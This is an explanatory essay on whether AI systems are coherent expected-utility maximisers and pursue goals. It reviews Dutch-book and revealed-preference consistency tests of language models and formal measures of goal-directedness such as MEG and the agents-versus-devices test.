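Even a machine that maximises expected utility need not pursue a goal in the ordinary sense, as Shah's twitching robot showed. Fernandez agrees but argues that we should ask whether treating a system as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the robot at least as well as a far longer one that models the whole world and works out which action maximises the robot's utility. A chess program, however, is usually easier to predict by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than we are to be like the chess program.

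Shah answered that if this depends on what the observer knows, it would wrongly imply that many people should worry about their laptop taking over the world, because their best model of it is that it is pursuing some goal. Fernandez's comparison of program lengths partly avoids the problem, because it does not depend on how much a particular person understands. But it gives us no reason to expect that advanced machines will be easier to predict from goals, and we would have to study them to find out.

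Grace makes a different objection to Shah. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but thinks we should judge its coherence against the preferences that produce it. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

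Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. We could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant's actual goals are a good membership and low costs, and it merely weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

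Grace guesses that such changes would usually make a machine more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it will also waste less effort working against itself. The guess seems plausible for machines that start with ordinary aims such as money or clicks, but Grace doubts that a truly incoherent agent would always have reason to reform.

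Shah responded that Grace's argument starts with an agent that already cares about something, whereas he had been disputing the claim that a machine must have goals because it is intelligent. He doubted that highly capable expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists, would care about anything, and questioned whether GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, did. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly (having some drive towards something at least some of the time) and having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). They largely agreed that coherence arguments could help explain a move from weak goals to strong ones, but that a machine's intelligence alone does not show that it has weak goals.

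The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented on Grace's post that this still left the main problem unsolved, because nobody could yet explain what it means for a real agent, as opposed to a mathematical one, to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a health-point system would be very useful if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Utility may likewise help predict an agent's choices without explaining much about how the agent makes them.

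### Future machines and past ones

The coherence argument is most convincing for a machine that has preferences, can detect conflicts between them, and loses more through those conflicts than it would by removing them. If future machines meet these conditions, we should expect them to pursue their aims more consistently over time. They might still have preferential gaps, and we can't infer their aims from the argument.

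The exploitation argument cannot show that past machines were rational. A thermostat switches at a set temperature but doesn't rank outcomes, so it has no conflicting preferences to correct. Where the argument does apply, it predicts that incoherent machines will lose resources until something changes, which would be impossible if machines had always been coherent. Grace observes that the pressure towards coherence has evidently not been strong enough to make humans or "our other artifacts" coherent. People still violate the axioms in well-known experiments after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

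Costly mistakes do not always lead to good corrections. After somebody apparently reset one seller's price for the fly book, the other seller's rule kept running unchanged. At Knight Capital, one attempt to repair the router spread the fault to every server.

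## Whether language models choose consistently

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It will answer almost any question, so researchers can offer it thousands of choices from a fixed list of options and check whether its answers are consistent. Some models have been almost perfectly consistent in simple choices between investments, but none has passed all of the harder tests.

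### Testing a finite set of answers

An experimenter can collect only finitely many answers, and some of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cannot be tested that way. No finite set of answers could refute continuity, for example, because the mixture that makes the agent indifferent might be one the experimenter did not offer.

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) suggests testing models with theorems designed for finite data. He discusses several conditions, each of which a set of answers meets exactly when some probability distribution or utility function fits them. If a model's answers meet one of these conditions, no further analysis of the same answers can show that they violate the corresponding standard of consistency. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with one another.

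### Dutch books

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the simplest of these theorems, which concerns probabilities. As in the earlier example of bets on rain, each stated probability is the price at which the model will buy or sell a $1 ticket on the event. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the model money whatever happens, exists if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

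If the prices come from a probability distribution, every ticket has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of tickets, so no combination can make a profit in every outcome. The converse has a geometric proof. The stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point, and the coherent points form a convex region. If the model's point lies outside that region, a flat surface separates the two, and the surface's coefficients give the stakes for a set of bets that profits in every outcome.

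Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to forecasts of share prices. They showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range, measured in standard deviations. One particularly incoherent set of answers included these three:

| Event | Stated probability | What a bettor should do |
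|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys the first two tickets for 0.2611 and sells the third for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one of the first two tickets and pays out 1/3 on the third. Otherwise no ticket pays anything. The bettor keeps 0.0111 in either case.

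Multiplying every stake by a million would multiply the profit by a million, so the size of the profit means nothing unless something limits the stakes. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book simply as present or absent. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the total stake to one unit and calculate the largest profit a bettor can guarantee:

L(p) = the maximum, over stakes with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of the lowest profit in any outcome

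where the profit in an outcome is the sum of bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the events that happen and −bᵢpᵢ for those that do not. L is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It also measures how far they are from coherence, since some coherent forecast differs from the stated one by at most L in every number. In the example, changing the three probabilities to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 removes the contradiction.

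Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 such forecasts, asking the 14 questions in each forecast in separate sessions. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its average guaranteed loss was 0.0021 per unit staked, and it lost at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 0.199 on average. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between.

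Coherence varied far more than accuracy did. The worst model's average loss was about 100 times the best model's, while Brier scores, the average squared error of the forecasts, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

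Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that language models are directly exploitable through Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) when their probabilities are incoherent, and through money pumps (cycles of trades that lose money) when their preferences are circular. Nobody actually bet against these models, so the losses only measure inconsistency. To profit, a real bettor would need a model that had money to spend and would trade at its stated prices.

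### Budgets and revealed preference

Afriat's theorem gives a similar test for preferences. The experimenter repeatedly gives a model a budget and a list of prices and records what it buys. If the model buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, its choice reveals that it ranks the first at least as high. If the other bundle was cheaper, the model must rank the first higher, assuming that more is better, because it could have bought the other and spent the remaining money on more goods.

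The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions between these comparisons. If a chain of choices reveals that a bundle X is at least as good as Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when the model bought Y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they fit some utility function that increases with every good. Without the requirement that the function increase, any choices would pass the test, because they would all fit a function that scores every bundle the same.

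Suppose a model buys rice and beans on two days with a budget of $9:

| Day | Price of rice | Price of beans | What it buys | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 rice, 4 beans | $6 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 rice, 1 beans | $6 |

On the first day, the model could have bought the second day's bundle and kept $3, so it must prefer the first bundle. By the same reasoning, its choice on the second day shows that it prefers the second bundle. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both choices.

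Economists measure the size of such a violation with the critical cost efficiency index. They multiply each day's spending by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a comparison only if the other bundle costs no more than the reduced amount. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradictions disappear. Here both comparisons no longer count once 9e is less than 6, so the index is 2/3. Loosely speaking, the model wasted up to a third of its money.

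An index of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency. Suppose that on the second day the model has $12 and buys 5 units of rice and 2 of beans. That bundle would have cost $9 on the first day, exactly what the model spent then, so the first choice reveals that the original bundle is at least as good. The original bundle cost only $6 on the second day, so the second choice reveals that the new bundle is better. This violates GARP, but the index is still 1 because any e below 1 removes the first comparison. Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

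Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, budget problems in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But, as Andrews points out, the problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A model can pass a test like this because the budgets allow few comparisons. If it had bought 5 rice and 2 beans on the first day and 2 rice and 5 beans on the second, neither bundle would have been affordable on the other day, so the two choices could not have contradicted each other.

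### Do models have stable utilities?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for consistency. They asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 510 on subjects from politics to personal fitness, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They reported that the fit improved as models became more capable, and concluded that value systems emerge in language models without anyone designing them.

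Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is a weak test. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. To use an invented example, a ladder might run from planting a few trees in a park to permanently protecting a whole forest. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another language model.

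They then had each model compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each combination of a ladder and an unrelated outcome. A curve passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, at 80.1%. The worst, at 10.1%, was a version of GLM-4.5 that had only the first stage of training.

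When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97% of the time on average, so disagreement about which versions were better does not fully explain the failures. A model might choose the forest over the park directly, yet choose the park over a cash prize more often than it chose the forest over the same prize.

The pass rate is an imperfect measure, however. A curve fails if the model chooses a better version even one time fewer in 20 trials than a worse one, though such a small difference may reflect a near tie. A flat curve passes, so a model that rejects all seven versions every time gets a perfect curve without showing that it noticed any difference between them. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose curves were unusually flat. With reasoning on, it had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a statistically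 reliable trend, 58%.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place on its ladder helped predict choices they had left out of the analysis. The models clearly tend to choose in the right direction, and a utility function can capture those tendencies and predict most choices, as Mazeika and colleagues found. But a large minority of the detailed comparisons still contradict it. The evidence is stronger for rough preferences than for a stable utility function.

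### Position and irrelevant options

Changing the order of the options can change a model's choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied this by offering twelve models a choice of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B". For open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the score the model gave each answer. For the others, they estimated the probability of each answer by asking repeatedly.

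They represented a portfolio's utility as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. One of their examples offers a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. With the percentages written as decimals, the second portfolio has the higher utility if β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees.

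The choices were almost perfectly transitive. The models also almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. But they did much worse on two other tests. In the first, the same portfolio appeared as both A and B, so each label should have had a probability of one half. In the second, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. Adding it changed the odds between the original two, which should have stayed the same.

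A model can fail in these ways and still rank options almost perfectly, because a small bias matters only when two options are close. Suppose being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score. A portfolio that is better by 2 points is chosen in either position, but one that is better by 0.2 is rejected whenever it comes second. The second test is also stricter than expected utility theory, which requires the order of the two original portfolios to stay the same but doesn't constrain the odds of choosing each.

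Position mattered much more in a study of moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which makes 21 pairs. The study used six sets of descriptions, grouped by severity, and presented every pair to each model in both orders.

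Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking of the seven wrongs, or produced different violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. Grok once ranked physical harm worst in the original order and second least bad in the reverse order. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results changed in three of its six sets. Two wrongs of similar severity are probably closer to a tie than most pairs of portfolios, so an option's position would have more influence.

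### Wording, roles and chance

A model can also contradict itself because it does not recognise that two descriptions refer to the same event. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books for this reason. Andrews argues that such failures should count against a model, because a coherent agent would give an event the same probability however it is described.

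Andrews and Sarkar tested how wording affected GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by changing one part of the question at a time. The forecasts became significantly less coherent when a note said that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence increased most when the note expressed optimism about the share or gave an admittedly uninformed guess of 70%. Some irrelevant notes raised the average loss about tenfold. Even if the optimism was evidence about the share, the answers should still have agreed with one another, because the same note accompanied all 14 questions.

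Giving the model a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but telling it to count those frequencies and use them as a starting point made the forecasts much less coherent. Asking all 14 questions together removed nearly all the incoherence. The model could apparently make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together, but it did not work out the related events when it saw only one question.

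Roles also complicate tests of consistency. A language model can answer as an economist, a frightened investor or a character in a novel, and there is no obvious reason why their preferences should match. Andrews therefore recommends testing consistency within one role at a time. A model can still choose inconsistently within a role, and he cites Wen (2025), who found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

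*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model prompted to simulate mild fear refused every gamble. These refusals are consistent with each other, and they contradict the model's calm answers only if we treat both sets as choices by the same agent. The paper also found that emotional prompts slightly lowered compliance with the axioms, so the prompts affected consistency as well as preferences.

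Random sampling explains little of this inconsistency, even though a model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a share question 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions improved coherence only modestly. Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the probabilities of the two possible answers, and still found contradictions. In these experiments, most of the inconsistency comes from how the model responds to the question, so asking again would not remove it.

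### Size and reasoning

Many recent models can produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that reasoning consistently increased the share of choices that satisfied them. They concluded that models often failed even basic requirements without it.

With reasoning on and no goal specified, the models also tended to choose the option with the highest expected payout. For example, such a model would choose a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better arithmetic. Some tests gave the model an explicit goal, and a model given a goal will choose more consistently once it calculates correctly.

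Ajayi and colleagues obtained less uniform results. The table gives the share of curves that passed their test.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT-5.4 models, had little effect on two others and made GLM-4.5 worse. It helped least on the subjects where models were least consistent. GPT-5.4 improved from 56% to 90% on choices about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on choices about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion in their training text.

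The table is also evidence against the claim that larger models are more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the small model may have gained consistency that it would not have developed by itself. The share forecasts are further evidence against the claim, because newer and more capable models were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B.

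The portfolio study and the moral study both relied on the model's first token, so the models could not reason before choosing. Their results may therefore understate how consistently the same models would choose if they reasoned first.

### How much inconsistency to allow

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same answers by setting different standards. Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to their 60 sets of moral choices, 12 for each model. A set passed the first test if the model followed a single ranking of the seven wrongs with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair, and 36 sets passed. The second test raised the minimum probability to 0.9, and only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

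Their third test allowed a model to have several rankings and pick one at random each time. Suppose a model judges theft worse than lying 60% of the time, lying worse than cheating 60% of the time, and theft worse than cheating only 40% of the time. By majority, its judgements run in a circle, so it fails the first test. But it would produce exactly these numbers by choosing at random among four rankings:

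| Ranking, worst first | How often the model uses it |
|---|---|
| Theft, lying, cheating | 40% |
| Lying, cheating, theft | 20% |
| Cheating, theft, lying | 20% |
| Cheating, lying, theft | 20% |

Each of these rankings is transitive, so a model that switched between them at random would pass the third test. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, so random switching cannot explain most of the inconsistency.

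The models' pass rate of 36 in 60 is much better than chance. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 questions with two options each, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking of seven items. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass about once in 416 attempts. The models' judgements had a good deal of structure, but not enough to rely on.

The number of comparisons also helps explain why Buchanan and Foster found nearly perfect transitivity and Wasson and colleagues did not. Buchanan and Foster scored three portfolios at a time. A set of seven wrongs contains 35 groups of three, and it passes only if none of those groups contains a circle. If each group passed 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole set would pass about half the time.

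Averaging can hide the problem completely. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the first and third tests, and their average rankings looked very similar. Yet for three of those four, the average ranking did not match the model's ranking in any set. The following made-up probabilities show how this can happen.

| Judgement | First set | Second set | Average |
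|---|---|---|---|
| Theft worse than lying | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Lying worse than cheating | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Theft worse than cheating | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The judgements in the first set form a cycle, and those in the second form the reverse cycle. The averages still give a clear ranking of theft, lying and cheating. Many studies of models' values average over questions in this way, so a stable ranking in their results is weak evidence that the model applies that ranking in any particular case.

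Whether choices count as consistent also depends on the axioms used. Qwen3, a small model that Tak and colleagues studied in detail, strongly preferred bets with known odds of 50% to bets with unknown odds. If an agent has this preference whichever of two colours wins the unknown bet, it would have to consider each colour less than 50% likely, although one of them must come up. This violates Savage's axioms, but Andrews notes that some people consider such caution desirable under real uncertainty, and economists have weaker axioms that permit it.

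Other researchers use "rationality" to mean something other than consistent choice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models psychological questionnaires, reasoning problems and tests for well-known human biases, and reported a high level of rationality overall. A model can do well on a questionnaire about self-reflection by describing itself as reflective, whether or not its choices are consistent.

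### What a pass shows

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because if the options are fixed and more is better, no utility function can account for choices that violate GARP. The third reading, that machines choose consistently enough to count as maximising expected utility, is therefore false of the models in these experiments, unless someone redescribes the options after seeing the answers.

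Passing a consistency test shows that at least one utility function or probability distribution fits the answers the model has given. Many usually fit, so the test does not identify which one. The model's next answer may also contradict them all. In the share forecasts, adding a question to the set could raise the guaranteed loss but never lower it.

Passing these tests also does not show that the utility function is a good one. Suppose a model always spends half its budget on peanuts and half on rice. It satisfies GARP at any prices, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities, but it would buy peanuts even for a customer with a peanut allergy. Andrews presents the tests as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models, because a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible aims and absurd beliefs.

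The answers may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves when given a task. Andrews and Sarkar caution that a model's stated probabilities may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Yamin and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Andrews, found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. A theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito would allow a stricter test of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function fit a model's choices under uncertainty, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to a language model.

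## How to test whether a system pursues a goal

Researchers test whether a system has a goal by studying how it acts, rather than whether its preferences are consistent. A language model can answer thousands of questions consistently without pursuing anything, and a mouse can chase cheese all day without consistent preferences about anything else. Every behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's twitching robot shows, so some behaviour must be able to fail the test for it to be useful. Three groups that include researchers from the AI company DeepMind have proposed formal tests, all drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it.

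### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting the same behaviour. A device description lists responses, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best route to it. The observer starts by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

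P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of square make 24 situations, and a device can respond to each with any of the four moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible lists of responses. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. The table converts the published results into odds.

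| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a system without a goal would be unlikely to get there.

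The test's main weakness is that its verdict depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but hundreds of trillions to one that it is an agent if they may occasionally change goals. The test could also classify a triangle as a device if it was pursuing something other than a balloon.

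### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison covers only what a system actually does, so an accidental effect can be mistaken for a goal. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The comparison also fails when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because the list of its responses is then as short as any description of a goal.

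They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. The test has three steps:

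1. The experimenter changes how one part of the world works, for example by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.
2. If the mouse now goes left, its choice depends on what the choice will achieve, so it counts as an agent. It should also switch if the ice changes so that it slips 75% of the time.
3. To separate ends from means, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

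The test requires a list of variables, experiments on how each depends on the others, and some way for the system to learn about each change. It then identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues proved that the test gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that every agent always responds in the best possible way. Real agents don't always do this, so a system that learns slowly could fail the test even though it pursues a goal.

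The procedure also requires the experimenter to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which the others behave. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who worked on this paper, later pointed out with other colleagues that the same mouse counts as an agent only when the model includes these labels.

### A score in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the earlier yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. Calculating it requires a candidate utility function, the system's policy or a record of its actions, and the ability to try out other policies in the same environment.

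Agents make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a) = e^(β·EU(a)) / Σ e^(β·EU(b))

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number β represents skill. At 0 the policy is random, at a high value it nearly always picks the best option, and below 0 it favours worse options. The score is then

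MEG = the maximum, over β, of the average of log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)

where n is the number of options and the average is over the actions the system really takes. For a series of decisions, the differences are added up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it −1. The model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), and is most accurate when β is the natural logarithm of 2, which makes this probability 0.8. Its average log probability is then 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, compared with −1 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

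| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG (bits) | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the two can be distinguished by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, as in the last column. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because halving β cancels it out. A system that cannot affect the outcome scores 0.

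If nobody knows what the goal might be, the observer can choose an outcome, score the system against every utility function that depends on it, and take the highest score. Any deterministic policy would get the maximum score if the utility function could depend on the system's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes in the world instead.

This helps only partly, because an outcome can reveal which action was taken. Suppose the twitching robot can either twitch or deliver a parcel, and the observer measures only whether the parcel arrives. The robot never delivers, so it gets the full 1 bit for the goal of leaving parcels undelivered. If it had four options and only one of them delivered the parcel, it would score log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits out of a possible 2, because a random policy would also leave the parcel undelivered three times out of four.

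MacDermott and colleagues found similar results in an experiment on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Policies with more random moves scored lower. When the target area was enlarged, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when the program could search for a better-fitting goal, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the target.

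MEG has two other serious limits. It may be impractical to compute for large systems, and it measures behaviour only in the situations a system actually encounters. So two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

### A thermostat, a look-up table and a game player

The tests give different verdicts on some familiar machines.

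| System | Agent or device? | Would it adapt? | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nearly a tie | No, but its designers would | The maximum, for keeping the room at the set temperature |
| Look-up table of winning moves | Agent, if the table is long enough | No, but its author might | High, for winning |
| Trained Go network | Agent | No, but its training process would | Probably high, but too hard to compute |

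Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler.

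To apply MEG, suppose the room is always either too cold or too warm and the thermostat can turn the heater on or off. The thermostat always picks the option that brings the room closer to 20 degrees, so it scores 1 bit per decision. With the cooler installed, it would always pick the worse option but still score 1 bit unless we used the signed version of MEG.

The tests differ more clearly on look-up tables. Orseau and colleagues model a device as a table of responses, and a table that makes a robot follow walls would count as a device on their test. But a table that lists the winning move in millions of positions would count as an agent, because its moves would be easier to predict from the goal of winning. It would also score well on MEG. It would fail the adaptation test, however, because its entries would stay the same if the rules of the game changed.

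Suppose one person worked out a table's entries by searching the game, and another filled in a table at random and, by extraordinary luck, got the same entries. The device comparison and MEG cannot distinguish the tables because they produce the same moves. The adaptation test can, if it includes the people who made the tables. If the game's rules had been different, the first person would have produced a different table, while the second would have had no reason to.

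The game player is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Kenton and colleagues would say that the training process pursues a goal but the finished network generally does not, because it can't adapt after training ends. An exact MEG score would require the expected result of every move in every position that came up, which nobody can calculate for Go.

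Which verdict we should prefer depends on why we are asking. Assuming that the network aims to win predicts its next move very well in ordinary Go. The same assumption would predict poorly if the rules changed, because the network would keep playing moves that suited the old rules. The adaptation test is therefore better for finding out how a machine will behave in new conditions, although it is harder to carry out.

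### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test of whether a system pursues a goal measures an objective property. The score measures how well a formal model fits the system, so observers who use different models will get different scores, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

Their most convincing argument is that different goals often lead to the same behaviour, and we could keep adding detail to our description of a goal forever. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin.

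In another case, two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what its rival will do, which depends on what the rival expects of it. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is weaker. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. MEG is 0 in this case, but they object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at cheese. The score is still correct, because a 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

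Looking inside a system may not show whether it pursues a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the tasks require different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference in some form. The classifier may have failed to find it, a possibility Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge.

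A defender can accept that the measures are relative. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative and describe its result as a subjective probability. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control over AI systems, replies that a formal measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit by specifying the candidate objectives. Once two observers agree on the goal, the outcomes and the environment, they will calculate the same MEG score. A car's speed is also relative, usually to the road, and we still regard it as a fact about the car.

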